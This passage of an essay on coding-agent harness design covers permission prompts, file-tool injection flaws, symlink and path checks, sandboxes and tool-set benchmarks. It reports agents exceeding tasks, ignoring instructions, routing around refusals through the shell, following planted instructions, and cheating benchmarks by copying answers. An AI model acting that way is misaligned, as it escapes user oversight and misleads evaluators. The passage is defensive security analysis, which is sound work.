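Removing the harmless prompts didn't make people more selective. The second group approved six of the seven unrequested actions more often than the first did, although the overall difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The third group did worse, but its result is harder to interpret because participants saw a prompt only when their own rules required one. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually approved the action when asked.

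People who know that a model or a rule has already filtered the prompts might trust the remaining ones more, but Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation. The experiment is also a limited guide to coding because its sessions averaged about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome them. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that removing harmless prompts automatically improves attention to the others.

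The benefit may be smaller still if developers barely look at read prompts, because removing them would then save clicks but little concentration. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. But removing read prompts could also help more than this suggests, because each quick approval of a harmless read might strengthen the habit of approving without looking.

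In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. A developer who has watched an agent behave well for months might therefore approve its requests quickly, even if it asks only four times a day.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that scrutiny declines over months as well as within a session. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure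 its quality directly. If the decline comes from long familiarity, a session with fewer prompts won't necessarily reverse it.

### An experiment that would settle it

No study cited here removed only the read prompts and then measured how people responded to the remaining prompts, though a fairly simple experiment could.

Researchers would randomly assign developers to two groups and give them the same long tasks, on copies of projects they already work on. Both groups would see prompts for edits and commands, but only one would also see prompts for searches and reads. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers would replace the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. They would choose its position at random but match it between the groups, so that when it appeared, both had worked for about the same time and seen the same number of edits and commands.

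They would also need to record how often each group refused harmless requests, since a developer who refuses everything isn't paying closer attention. Recording the time spent on each prompt would help too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats review times that fall while approval rates stay steady as a possible sign of fading attention.

The experiment would have to be large because people catch so few dangerous commands. If 5% of the group with read prompts refused the dangerous command, compared with 10% of the group without them, the standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 430 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic recruited more than the total of about 860, but developers working on familiar projects would be harder to find than paid testers. Ideally, an organisation that doesn't sell coding agents would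 run the experiment.

A third group could use a sandbox and see only the few prompts that appear when the agent asks to act outside it. If those developers still approved most of the dangerous requests, the cause would have to be something other than the number of prompts.

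## What a file tool must get right to be trusted

Letting an agent search and read files without permission prompts is safe only if its file tools do nothing else. The harness can't confirm this from a tool call, which contains only the tool's name and inputs. The tool's code determines what the call does, and that code normally runs with the user's full access, so a tool named "find" could do more than search.

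### A search tool that can do more than search

The quickest way to build a search tool is to insert the model's search term into a shell command and run it. If the shell then treats part of the term as an instruction, the search tool can do almost anything the shell tool can. It is more dangerous than the shell tool in one respect, because the harness's developers believed it was harmless and let it skip the permission prompts, and perhaps the automated reviewer and the sandbox. This may leave nothing to limit the damage.

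At least two products have had this combination of faults. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, the file-search tool in Antigravity, Google's development tool with a built-in agent, didn't validate its input and ran before the checks of Secure Mode, the strictest setting, until Google fixed the flaw in February 2026. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026), the file-search tool in CAI, a framework for cybersecurity agents, passed unvalidated input to the shell and ran without approval because CAI treated the underlying search program as safe. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) still listed no fixed release in May.

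*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends single-purpose tools over a shell. For an application that only needs to write a file, it suggests building a tool that does just that. But its list of common mistakes includes tools that are meant to run one specific shell command but don't block others.

### Keeping inputs away from the shell

CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in a joint alert with the FBI that developers have long been able to prevent such flaws by clearly separating user input from the contents of a command. In a coding agent, that input is whatever the model writes in the tool's fields.

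The safest choice is a search library, which runs inside the harness and doesn't start another program. If the harness relies on a separate program such as ripgrep, it can start that program directly with a fixed list of arguments, in line with CISA's advice to keep commands and arguments apart:

```
["rg", "--line-number", "--", pattern, folder]
```

The model supplies only `pattern` and `folder`. No shell parses this argument list, so a semicolon in the pattern is just another character to search for.

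Even with a fixed list, a program can parse a search term that begins with a dash as one of its own options. The `--` prevents this by marking the end of ripgrep's options. MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this problem "argument injection". University of Bamberg's *CWE-88* warns that developers may assume a program will process only the options they specified. That assumption can be even stronger once they have blocked attempts to add a separate command.

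A tool must handle every field with the same care. One that handles the search pattern correctly can still be unsafe if it pastes the folder name or the file type into a command. If a field has only a few valid values, as Grep's output mode does, the tool should reject anything else. CyberScoop reports that Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, which disclosed the Antigravity flaw, told developers to audit every built-in tool field that reaches a shell command.

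Developers should also avoid using a free-text field for extra options to fill gaps in a tool's features. Some search programs have options that write files or run other programs, so the harness would have to check each option, much as a command checker does. The Grep tool, for example, can't list files that contain no match. A separate true-or-false field would add that feature without requiring those checks.

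### Finding out where a path leads

The harness has to determine whether a path leads to a permitted place, and it can get this wrong if it checks only the path's text. `/home/maya/shop-old` begins with the same characters as the project folder `/home/maya/shop` but is a different folder. A path can also contain `..`, which moves up one level and may lead out of the project.

Symbolic links are harder to handle. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder, and most programs follow it automatically. The harness therefore has to work out the file's real path before deciding whether to allow access.

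Claude Code checks both the requested path and the real one. Anthropic describes different tests for allow and deny rules:

| Paths that match the rule | Allow rule | Deny rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Requested path only | Doesn't apply | Blocks the read |
| Real path only | Doesn't apply | Blocks the read |
| Both | Allows the read | Blocks the read |

Suppose `/home/maya/shop/notes.txt` is a link to `/home/maya/private/notes.txt`. A rule that allows reads in `shop` doesn't cover the link, because the real file is elsewhere. A rule that denies reads in `private` does block it, even though the requested path is outside that folder. Claude Code applies both rules in the stricter way when the requested path and the real path differ. If it checked only the requested path, anyone who could add a link to the project could give Claude Code access to files outside the project.

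The folder named in a rule can itself be a link. On macOS, `/etc`, which holds system settings, is a link to `/private/etc`. A user who denies access to `/etc` presumably wants to protect those files under either name. Claude Code now applies such a rule to both, but before version 2.1.268 the rule did not apply to requests that used `/private/etc`.

Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools refuse an operation if they can't work out where the path leads, for example because two links point to each other. Edit and Write are stricter than Read and also refuse to write to a path that is itself a link, directing the model to the link's target. A write can still pass through a linked folder. If that would take it outside the working directory in auto mode, Claude Code shows the user the real path and asks for approval, unless an allow rule covers the write.

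A correct permission decision can also go out of date if a test run or another background process replaces the file with a link after the permission check but before the tool opens the file. Claude Code therefore confirms on opening that the path still leads to the approved location.

In the strongest version of this check, the tool opens the file, examines which file the operating system actually opened, and reads only through that file handle, so later changes to the path have no effect. The handle is close to one of Hardy's capabilities because it both identifies one file and grants access to it.

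### Network paths

On Windows, just looking up a path that leads to another computer can send that computer the user's login credentials. The harness therefore has to recognise these paths from their text and get approval before it looks them up.

Claude Code prompts the user before reading network paths such as `\\server\share\file` on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it prompts for paths under `/net`, which can connect to another computer automatically. Since version 2.1.292, the prompt appears even if a hook approves the read. In auto mode, the user decides instead of the classifier. But Claude Code refuses the read in the mode that never prompts, and normally runs it in the mode that bypasses permissions.

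A developer who regularly works with files on a company server can avoid the repeated prompts by mapping the server's folder to a local path, such as a drive letter on Windows, and adding that path to the working directory. That way, the developer deliberately connects to a known computer before the agent starts work.

### Limits on output and time

A read-only search can still make an agent unusable. With some search software, a badly written pattern can run almost indefinitely on one long line, and a search for a very common word can return more text than the model can hold. File tools therefore need limits on running time, memory and result size.

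A tool that reaches a limit must report it. Otherwise, the model may conclude that a function is unused when the remaining calls to it are in files the tool never reached.

### The same policy for every tool

Antigravity's strictest setting failed because the search tool ran before the setting's checks. The general remedy is to check every access, a principle called complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey. OWASP recommends applying it to every request a model makes to other systems through its tools.

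Claude Code follows this principle for its permission rules but not for its sandbox, which covers only shell commands. Anthropic explains that a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from reading a file but doesn't stop the Read tool. A `Read` deny rule covers both, because Claude Code also uses those rules when it sets up the sandbox.

Anthropic notes that built-in tools such as Read and Edit run inside the Claude Code process and don't start arbitrary code. That is a reasonable basis for leaving them outside the sandbox, but it depends on the tools being built correctly. If a flaw let a file tool start other programs, those programs would run outside the sandbox too.

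Users who don't want to depend on this can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which also confines the file tools. Anthropic cautions that the agent could still leak any data it can read if it has network access, and change the project if it has write access.

Checking every tool call can still miss what a tool does. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker with mathematical proofs for its core functions. Those proofs can show that the checker applies its policy correctly, but the design assumes that tools "perform only declared effects". The proofs would still hold if a search tool violated that assumption by secretly deleting a file.

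Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested this kind of deception. One of their tools checked whether a proposed code change was well formed, as it was supposed to, but also deleted a system file. The tool call and its output both looked normal, and two defences that judged only calls and outputs let the deletion through. A third avoided it only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never used the tool. Another defence watched the operating system and correctly identified the deletion, but stopped the program only after the file was gone.

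AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It holds each request until it decides whether to allow it. Fixed rules decide common cases, and a model judges the rest by how safe they are and how necessary they seem for the task. If AgentBouncer refuses a request, the tool gets an ordinary permission error and the model receives a note about what happened, so the agent can continue with the rest of its work.

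Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, some through malicious tools and others through planted instructions, scripts or project tests. AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% without a defence to 10.6%, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed with it in place. It added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each ordinary task. That delay is acceptable when an agent works alone on a long task, but a developer waiting for each reply would notice it.

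The experiment shows that a harmless-looking tool call is weak evidence of what the tool will do. *Kairos* (2026) puts its checks where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so they don't depend on which tool the agent uses. The experiment doesn't measure how often built-in file tools fail, because its malicious tools were built to deceive and it assumed that the harness came from a trustworthy vendor.

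### Testing file tools and command checkers

The main reply to the objection is that these requirements are few, and developers can test each of them:

| Requirement | A suitable test |
| :- | :- |
| The shell never reads the inputs | Search for text that contains shell punctuation, and confirm that the tool only reports matches |
| Inputs can't become options | Search for text that begins with a dash |
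| The harness checks the real path | Request a link that leads outside the project, and expect a prompt |
| The tool checks again on opening | Replace an approved file with a link, and expect a refusal |
| Output and time have limits | Search a very large file, and expect a result marked as incomplete |
| Every tool follows the same policy | Deny access to one file, then try every built-in tool on it |

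A developer can check for a free-text options field by reading the tool's definition. The requirements apply to all file tools, so Read, Grep and Glob can share the same well-tested code for checking paths.

A command checker has much more to get right than a file tool. Besides the exceptions for `find`, `git` and `ps`, Claude Code has one for `file`, which identifies a file's type but has options that make it open other files. It has another for `docker`, whose options can send an otherwise harmless command to a different server. An update to any permitted program can add options that need further exceptions, whereas a file tool built on a library gains options only when its own developers add them.

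Complete mediation is the hardest requirement to test, because developers first have to find every route from the agent to the system. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for agents, shows how easily they can miscount. An earlier version claimed that its checks covered all 123 routes. A rebuilt test later found 59 routes, only 43 of which had checks, and the paper withdrew the claim. It now makes a narrower but more useful claim of full coverage for only the built-in functions and MCP tools that agents can call, and reports that six system-call routes still lack checks.

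Path checks also need maintenance. Anthropic corrected its handling of linked folders and network paths long after releasing Claude Code, and each operating system has its own kinds of link. File tools still have an advantage over shell commands here, because the way files are located changes far more slowly than the options of several dozen programs.

### What the two flaws count against

The unsafe input handling in both Antigravity and CAI was an implementation error. The fix was well known before either product existed, and it doesn't require giving up the file tool. Both tools had the narrow interface of a dedicated file tool, but their code could do more than that interface offered. They were closer to shell commands that had skipped the command checker, so we can infer little from them about a tool that uses a search library and checks its paths.

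The exemption from checks is partly a fault of the design. Dedicated file tools save prompts because the harness runs them with fewer checks, so a flaw in one can do unusual damage. But the tools don't have to skip every check. Codex reads project files without prompting while keeping those reads inside its sandbox, and a dedicated file tool could do the same. The user would see no additional prompts, and a flaw in the tool would expose only what the sandbox permits.

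Design alone does not ensure that a file tool meets these requirements, which developers often neglect. Smith (2012) wrote in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". In 2024, CISA still described flaws of this general kind as prevalent, despite the well-known remedy. More file tools will probably turn out to have such flaws, particularly in small projects where nobody has audited the code.

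These two cases give developers good reason to check whether a harness's file tools pass anything to a shell, and whether they run inside the sandbox, before trusting them. Two cases are too few to show whether file tools fail more often than command checkers, which can also fail. Claude Code's checker once had a flaw that let commands skip the approval prompt.

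## Whether limits on file tools hold when the agent also has a shell

A file tool can meet all these requirements and still protect very little, because most coding agents also have a shell. Suppose the `.env` file in the project `/home/maya/shop` holds the password for a payment service. If the developer writes a rule that denies reads of `.env`, the Read tool will refuse to open it. But shell commands and any programs they start run under the developer's account, which can open the file.

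### The redundancy objection

An agent with an unrestricted shell can do everything the file tools do, since ordinary programs can read, search, edit and delete files. Limits that apply only to the file tools therefore restrict the agent very little. They may do harm if a user sees that the Read tool is blocked from opening a file and assumes that the agent can't access it.

In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) describes the security measures in other coding agents as "mostly security theater". Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code, the only sure way to stop private data from leaving the machine is to cut off the network, which would make the agent mostly useless. Zechner's own agent, pi, runs any command without prompts or checks. Zechner suggests that worried users run pi in a container, and pi can also start with only its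 read and search tools.

In 77 of the 290 public reports they studied of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found a "shell loophole", in which limits on the built-in tools didn't apply to shell commands. The loophole affected reads, writes and deletions. An agent can use it without being under attack, because a model that meets a refusal often tries another approach.

The objection is right about an unrestricted shell. Zechner's broader claim is too strong, because agents can do a good deal of work offline, as Codex does by default. Only a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses approval prompts, although Zechner writes that everybody already works without them.

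### What a rule against reading a file covers

Anthropic documents how far a `Read` deny rule extends in Claude Code. The table shows its coverage when the sandbox is off.

| How the file's contents could reach the model | Does the rule apply? |
| :- | :- |
| A built-in file tool, such as Read | Yes |
| A file the user mentions in a request, or text selected in a connected editor | Yes |
| A shell command that Claude Code recognises and that names the file, such as `cat` or `head` | Yes |
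| A redirection that feeds the file to a command | Yes |
| A shell search of a whole folder that doesn't name the file | No |
| A program that opens the file for itself, such as a script | No |

In the first four cases, the harness has a path to compare with the rule. In the last two, the file's path doesn't appear in the command, so the harness would have to determine what the program will do.

The last case can matter even if nobody is trying to evade the rule. The shop's test suite probably loads `.env` when it starts, because the payment code needs the password. If a test fails and prints the settings it used, the harness passes the password to the model with the rest of the output.

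A `.claudeignore` file has no effect, although its name suggests that it hides files from the agent. A mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a user's own deny rule blocks, unless the machine has settings managed by an organisation or the user is signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan. The University of Vermont advises using managed deny rules, which users can't override, for paths that Claude should never touch.

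Cursor's protection has the same gap. Its users list private files in `.cursorignore`. According to a reply in *Documentation feedback*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, the built-in tools always check this list, but it restricts shell commands only when they run in Cursor's sandbox. A reply in another thread, *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, calls this a known limitation. It advises users with sensitive data to approve every terminal command manually and not to pre-approve commands that print files. The user must then judge each command, but a request to run tests doesn't show which files the tests will open.

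### Removing the shell

One answer to the objection is to remove the shell when a task doesn't need it. If the agent can't start other programs, the harness's path checks cover all its file access, as long as the file tools work properly. But the user also has to check for other tools that can run code. Claude Code's Monitor tool also runs shell commands, and Anthropic notes that hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

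This works for explaining unfamiliar code, reviewing a proposed change or drafting a plan. Zechner warns users who start pi with only its read and search tools that they "won't be happy with that", and complains that planning in Claude Code is nearly impossible without approving many commands. This criticism is fair when a plan depends on the project's Git history or on what a program does when it runs. It applies less to a helper agent that only reads, since the main agent can run commands if the helper's findings require it.

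An agent that keeps its edit tools can still change a script that the developer later runs, so the developer has to review such edits first or remove the edit tools as well.

One compromise for automated runs, which Anthropic gives as an example, is to pre-approve the Read tool and the exact command `npm test` in a mode that allows only pre-approved tools. The agent can run the tests, but it can't edit the test script or run a different command that changes something. The tests themselves can still read `.env`.

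### Extending the limits to the shell

Most coding tasks need a shell, so a more general solution is to apply the same path limits to shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox enforces `Read` deny rules, so no sandboxed command can open `.env`. This covers the last two rows of the table.

Without such a rule, turning on the sandbox doesn't stop shell commands from reading sensitive files. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working directory and a temporary folder, but Anthropic says it can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the user has to name them.

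Commands can also end up running outside the sandbox:

- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. An allow rule that matches the command approves this second attempt without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.
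- Users can exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as `docker`. Exempt commands have the user's full access, so broad exemptions can undo the protection.

Blocking `.env` completely would stop the shop's tests from using the payment service. Claude Code can instead mask a password, which gives sandboxed commands a placeholder. The sandbox's proxy, which handles their network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real password in requests to approved sites. The tests can then use the password but can't print it for the model to read. Masking depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, masking works only for environment variables, and Claude Code blocks the files it would otherwise mask.

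Codex reads text files through the shell, so it has less to coordinate. In an example OpenAI gives for its beta permission system, commands can write to the project and read the system files that common developer tools need, but can't open any file whose name ends in `.env`, even when the surrounding folder is writable.

YoloFS offers finer control, letting a user allow access to a path, make it read-only, require a prompt for all access or only for writes, or deny it entirely. Zhong and colleagues let users change these rules while the agent works because nobody can predict every file a task will need.

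A sandbox can also weaken the requirement to approve edits. With the sandbox's auto-allow setting, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, even if they change project files. This applies even in Manual mode, where the Edit tool would prompt for the same change. A developer who wants to approve every edit can choose the sandbox's other setting, which keeps the normal prompts for shell commands.

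### Using file tools only as guidance

A developer can also accept the objection and still keep the file tools, because they spare the user some approval prompts and catch some mistakes, even if they can't stop an attacker. When the Read tool refuses to open `.env`, for example, a cooperative model may treat the file as off limits and not try to read it through the shell.

The value of a limit on file tools depends on what usually goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that the model had taken a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports and had followed injected instructions in 21. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the user's entire home directory. A limit on the search tool would catch this mistake if the model used that tool rather than the shell. Public reports probably understate attacks, because victims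 may never notice a quiet theft, but the reports suggest that a limit is useful even if it catches only mistakes.

Guidance alone isn't enough to protect a live password. A model following an attacker's instructions may try other routes to the file, and even without an attacker, models ignored the user's instructions in 38 of the reports. Relying on guidance makes more sense for a project that has good backups and no secrets the agent can reach.

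### Why an unprompted read can do harm

In computer security, integrity means protecting data from unwanted changes, and confidentiality means keeping it from people who shouldn't see it. The usual argument for letting agents read without prompts, including Zup's, concerns only integrity.

Unless the model runs locally, the contents of every file the agent reads go to the model provider. They also remain in the conversation, and a later tool call could include them in a web request, a commit or a comment on a public issue. To catch a leaked password, someone reviewing that call would have to recognise it, even if the agent had read it an hour earlier.

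An agent can also read planted instructions. If it has read both a secret and an attacker's request to send that secret somewhere, it needs only network access to comply. Zechner describes the danger as a combination of private data, code execution and network access, but an agent with file tools and a web-fetching tool can leak data without running any code. Removing the shell therefore protects integrity more than confidentiality, unless the user also restricts the web tools. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed sites doesn't apply to WebFetch, which follows its own permission rules.

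Limiting network access helps, but Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let data leak. Limits on files and on the network also depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out the user's private keys if network access were unrestricted, or alter the system to regain network access if file access were unrestricted.

The two kinds of harm also call for different remedies. A developer can restore a deleted file from Git or a backup, but the owner of a leaked password has to replace it, and may not know that it leaked. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 8% described harm the user never noticed, typically involving stolen credentials. Protection against leaks has to work before the agent reads the file, or at least before the data leaves the machine.

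Denying access to a few sensitive files and limiting network access protect more than a prompt for every read, and they interrupt the developer less. Users approve nearly every prompt, and most project files contain no secrets.

### Blocking reads outside the project

Many sensitive files are outside the project. Zhong and colleagues found harm to files outside the project in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose location they could establish: 15% involved harm to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets.

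The Claude Code setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` makes the file tools refuse reads outside the working directory. Without it, the permission mode determines what happens to those reads. The first time the agent reads outside the working directory in auto mode, Claude Code offers to turn the setting on. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code refuses a read, it tells the model to ask the user to add the folder. Files that Claude Code needs to operate stay readable.

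Limits on file access are weaker for shell commands unless the commands run in the sandbox. Claude Code prompts for approval when a command it recognises would read a file outside the working directory, or when it can't trace where a command would read. But a test script can open files that aren't named in the command that runs it, and Claude Code can't check those.

The sandbox closes this gap when the setting is on. Sandboxed commands lose access to the user's home directory and other places that normally hold personal files, such as external drives. Claude Code then restores access to the working directory and a few files that commands need, including the user's Git settings but not saved Git passwords.

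A downloaded project can turn the block on but can't turn off one that the user has set. It also can't get around the block by listing extra folders in its settings, because the block exempts only folders that the user or an administrator adds. The block doesn't protect `.env`, which is inside the project and still needs a deny rule.

A companion setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops the editing tools from changing files outside the working directory. It doesn't restrict shell commands, so Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for those.

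Strict blocks can also stop legitimate work. In Zhong and colleagues' 112 file tasks, Gemini CLI completed 92% of those inside the project but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access. Claude Code, which asked the user instead, completed 97% of the outside tasks. Those tasks were designed to require outside files, so strict blocks would disrupt a typical project less. A developer who needs a shared library in `/home/maya/common` can allow access to that one folder.

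### Four configurations compared

The table assumes the user has denied reads of `.env` and blocked reads outside the project, and the file tools work properly. An "open" shell runs commands without a sandbox or routine prompts. For the sandboxed shells, the user has turned off retries outside the sandbox, exempted no commands from it and allowed access only to chosen sites. An action is "only discouraged" if instructions or partial checks make it less likely but can't reliably prevent it.

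| Configuration | Enforced | Only discouraged |
| :- | :- | :- |
| File tools only | The agent can't run commands. The harness refuses reads of `.env` and of files outside the project. | Following planted instructions. Writing harmful code, if the agent has an edit tool. Sending out what it has read, if it has a web tool. |
| File tools and an open shell | The harness applies the read limits to the file tools. It also refuses recognised commands that name `.env`. | Reading `.env` or outside files through another program. Changing any file the user can change. Sending data anywhere. |
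| File tools and a sandboxed shell | The harness limits the file tools. The operating system applies the same read limits to commands, confines their writes and restricts their network access. | Harmful changes inside the project. Sending project data to an allowed site or through a web tool. |
| Sandboxed shell only | The operating system applies one set of limits to every command the agent uses to read or change files, and restricts network access. | Harmful changes inside the project. Sending project data to an allowed site. |

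## How each design affects accuracy, speed and cost

A design that rarely interrupts the user is of little use if it makes the agent's work worse. Mistakes also lead to more approval prompts, because the agent needs more edits and test runs to fix them, and most designs still require approval for these. A search tool reduces prompts only if the model uses it, and a model that has trouble using the tool can run the same search through the shell instead.

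### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from public GitHub projects and tests check their fixes. In 2024, researchers used it to make an influential case for dedicated tools. Their agent, SWE-agent, had purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18% of a 300-issue subset, compared with 11% for the same model with a plain shell.

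In 2025, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a different subset of the benchmark.

The main difference between these results is the model. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at programming than GPT-4 Turbo, and the issues were different too. A strong model can evidently do well with only a shell, but it might do even better with file tools. Researchers would have to test the same model with both sets of tools to find out.

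### The September 2026 harness study

Fan, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), using Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3. They built their own harness and varied three parts of it: the tool set, a task plan that the model keeps up to date, and the way the harness shortens a long conversation. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

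The study covers 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, but only eight pairs of them compare tool sets. In one combination of each pair, the model had a shell and seven other tools, for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files and for fetching web pages. In the other, it had only the shell.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved, all tools | Solved, shell only | Cost per task, all tools | Cost per task, shell only |
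| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
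| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

Four of the eight differences in success are statistically significant. These are the differences for the 30B model on Terminal-Bench and for every model except the 120B on SWE-bench. The 550B model did better with the shell on SWE-bench, while in the other three cases the models did better with the full tool set.

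The smallest model did badly with only a shell largely because it kept calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Its low cost in the table is therefore mostly due to stopping early. Mistral also often stopped too soon on SWE-bench, where 32.8% of its shell-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with all tools.

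The largest model did more with each command. On SWE-bench, it made 32% fewer calls with only a shell, solved slightly more issues and cost about half as much. Fan and colleagues say that models good with a shell save the most on command-line tasks, but their figures don't support this. On Terminal-Bench, the 550B model saved a smaller share than on SWE-bench, and Mistral cost more with only a shell.

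### Other parts of the harness

The study doesn't show that the file tools alone caused these differences, because removing them also changed the model's instructions. In the full version, the harness checked that the model had read a file before editing it, and it looked for errors in Python files after each edit. Changes made through the shell got neither check. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of these changes. They also ran each task only once per setting.

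Other parts of a harness can matter as much as the tools. When the conversation was limited to 32,000 tokens, shortening old material raised success on SWE-bench by an average of 35.7 percentage points, because most runs otherwise ran out of space. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed only how the harness shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. In a small context window, these changes raised the number of issues solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

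Comparing finished products reveals little about file tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. None of the three agents led consistently, and switching agents changed about as many task results as rerunning the same agent. However, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks with two models. It found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. The study links the gap in token use to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command.

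### Adding file tools to a shell

Most coding agents need a shell, so the practical choice is usually whether to add file tools. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has only a shell with one that also has tools for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file. Three models each made ten attempts at each of 65 issues.

Both versions succeeded in a similar share of attempts, but the tools made success more repeatable. The table shows the estimated chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all succeed, and the average number of steps per attempt.

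| Model | Nine successes, shell only | Nine successes, tools added | Steps, shell only | Steps, tools added | Change in input tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 64 | 43 | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 56 | 59 | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 74 | 80 | +20% |

Qwen, the weakest model, gained the most because it made many more basic mistakes. With only a shell, it averaged 1.64 edits per attempt that broke the code and 0.96 malformed commands. With the added tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. The two stronger models rarely made such mistakes, so they gained less, and the extra steps added to their cost. Since broken edits were the most common mistake, the edit tool may have helped more than the search and view tools.

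*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of office work, found no benefit from adding dedicated tools to a shell. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks that often involved chat, shared documents and spreadsheets. Adding the tools lowered the average score by 0.6 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, both well within the margin of error. Removing the shell and leaving only the tools lowered it by about 25 and 6 points, respectively. The tools covered whole office services, so this is only indirect evidence about Grep or Read.

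The shell also gave the agents ways to cheat. During development, Mak and colleagues saw agents use it to copy answers from the benchmark's public code, or to read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. Without such precautions, a higher score with a shell can partly reflect access that the designers never meant to give.

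In one experiment, dedicated search tools performed better than a shell limited to reading. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, asked models to find the code that an issue required changing. One harness had tools for searching, reading and listing files. Another had a shell that accepted only eleven standard programs, such as `grep`, `find` and `cat`, joined by pipes, which is close to what a command checker approves as read-only. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the dedicated tools displayed all the relevant code in 25% of attempts, and the shell in 12%. Bellam calls this analysis exploratory, and the model is much smaller than those in commercial agents.

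Developers can also give a dedicated tool abilities that `grep` lacks. Bellam added a search that finds code by meaning, along with tools that trace connections between functions. With these additions, a 4-billion-parameter model found the right code in 21% of attempts instead of 11%, and took 13 seconds instead of 20. A 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 29% to 31%, mainly because it already found the code more often with a plain search.

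### Round trips and output

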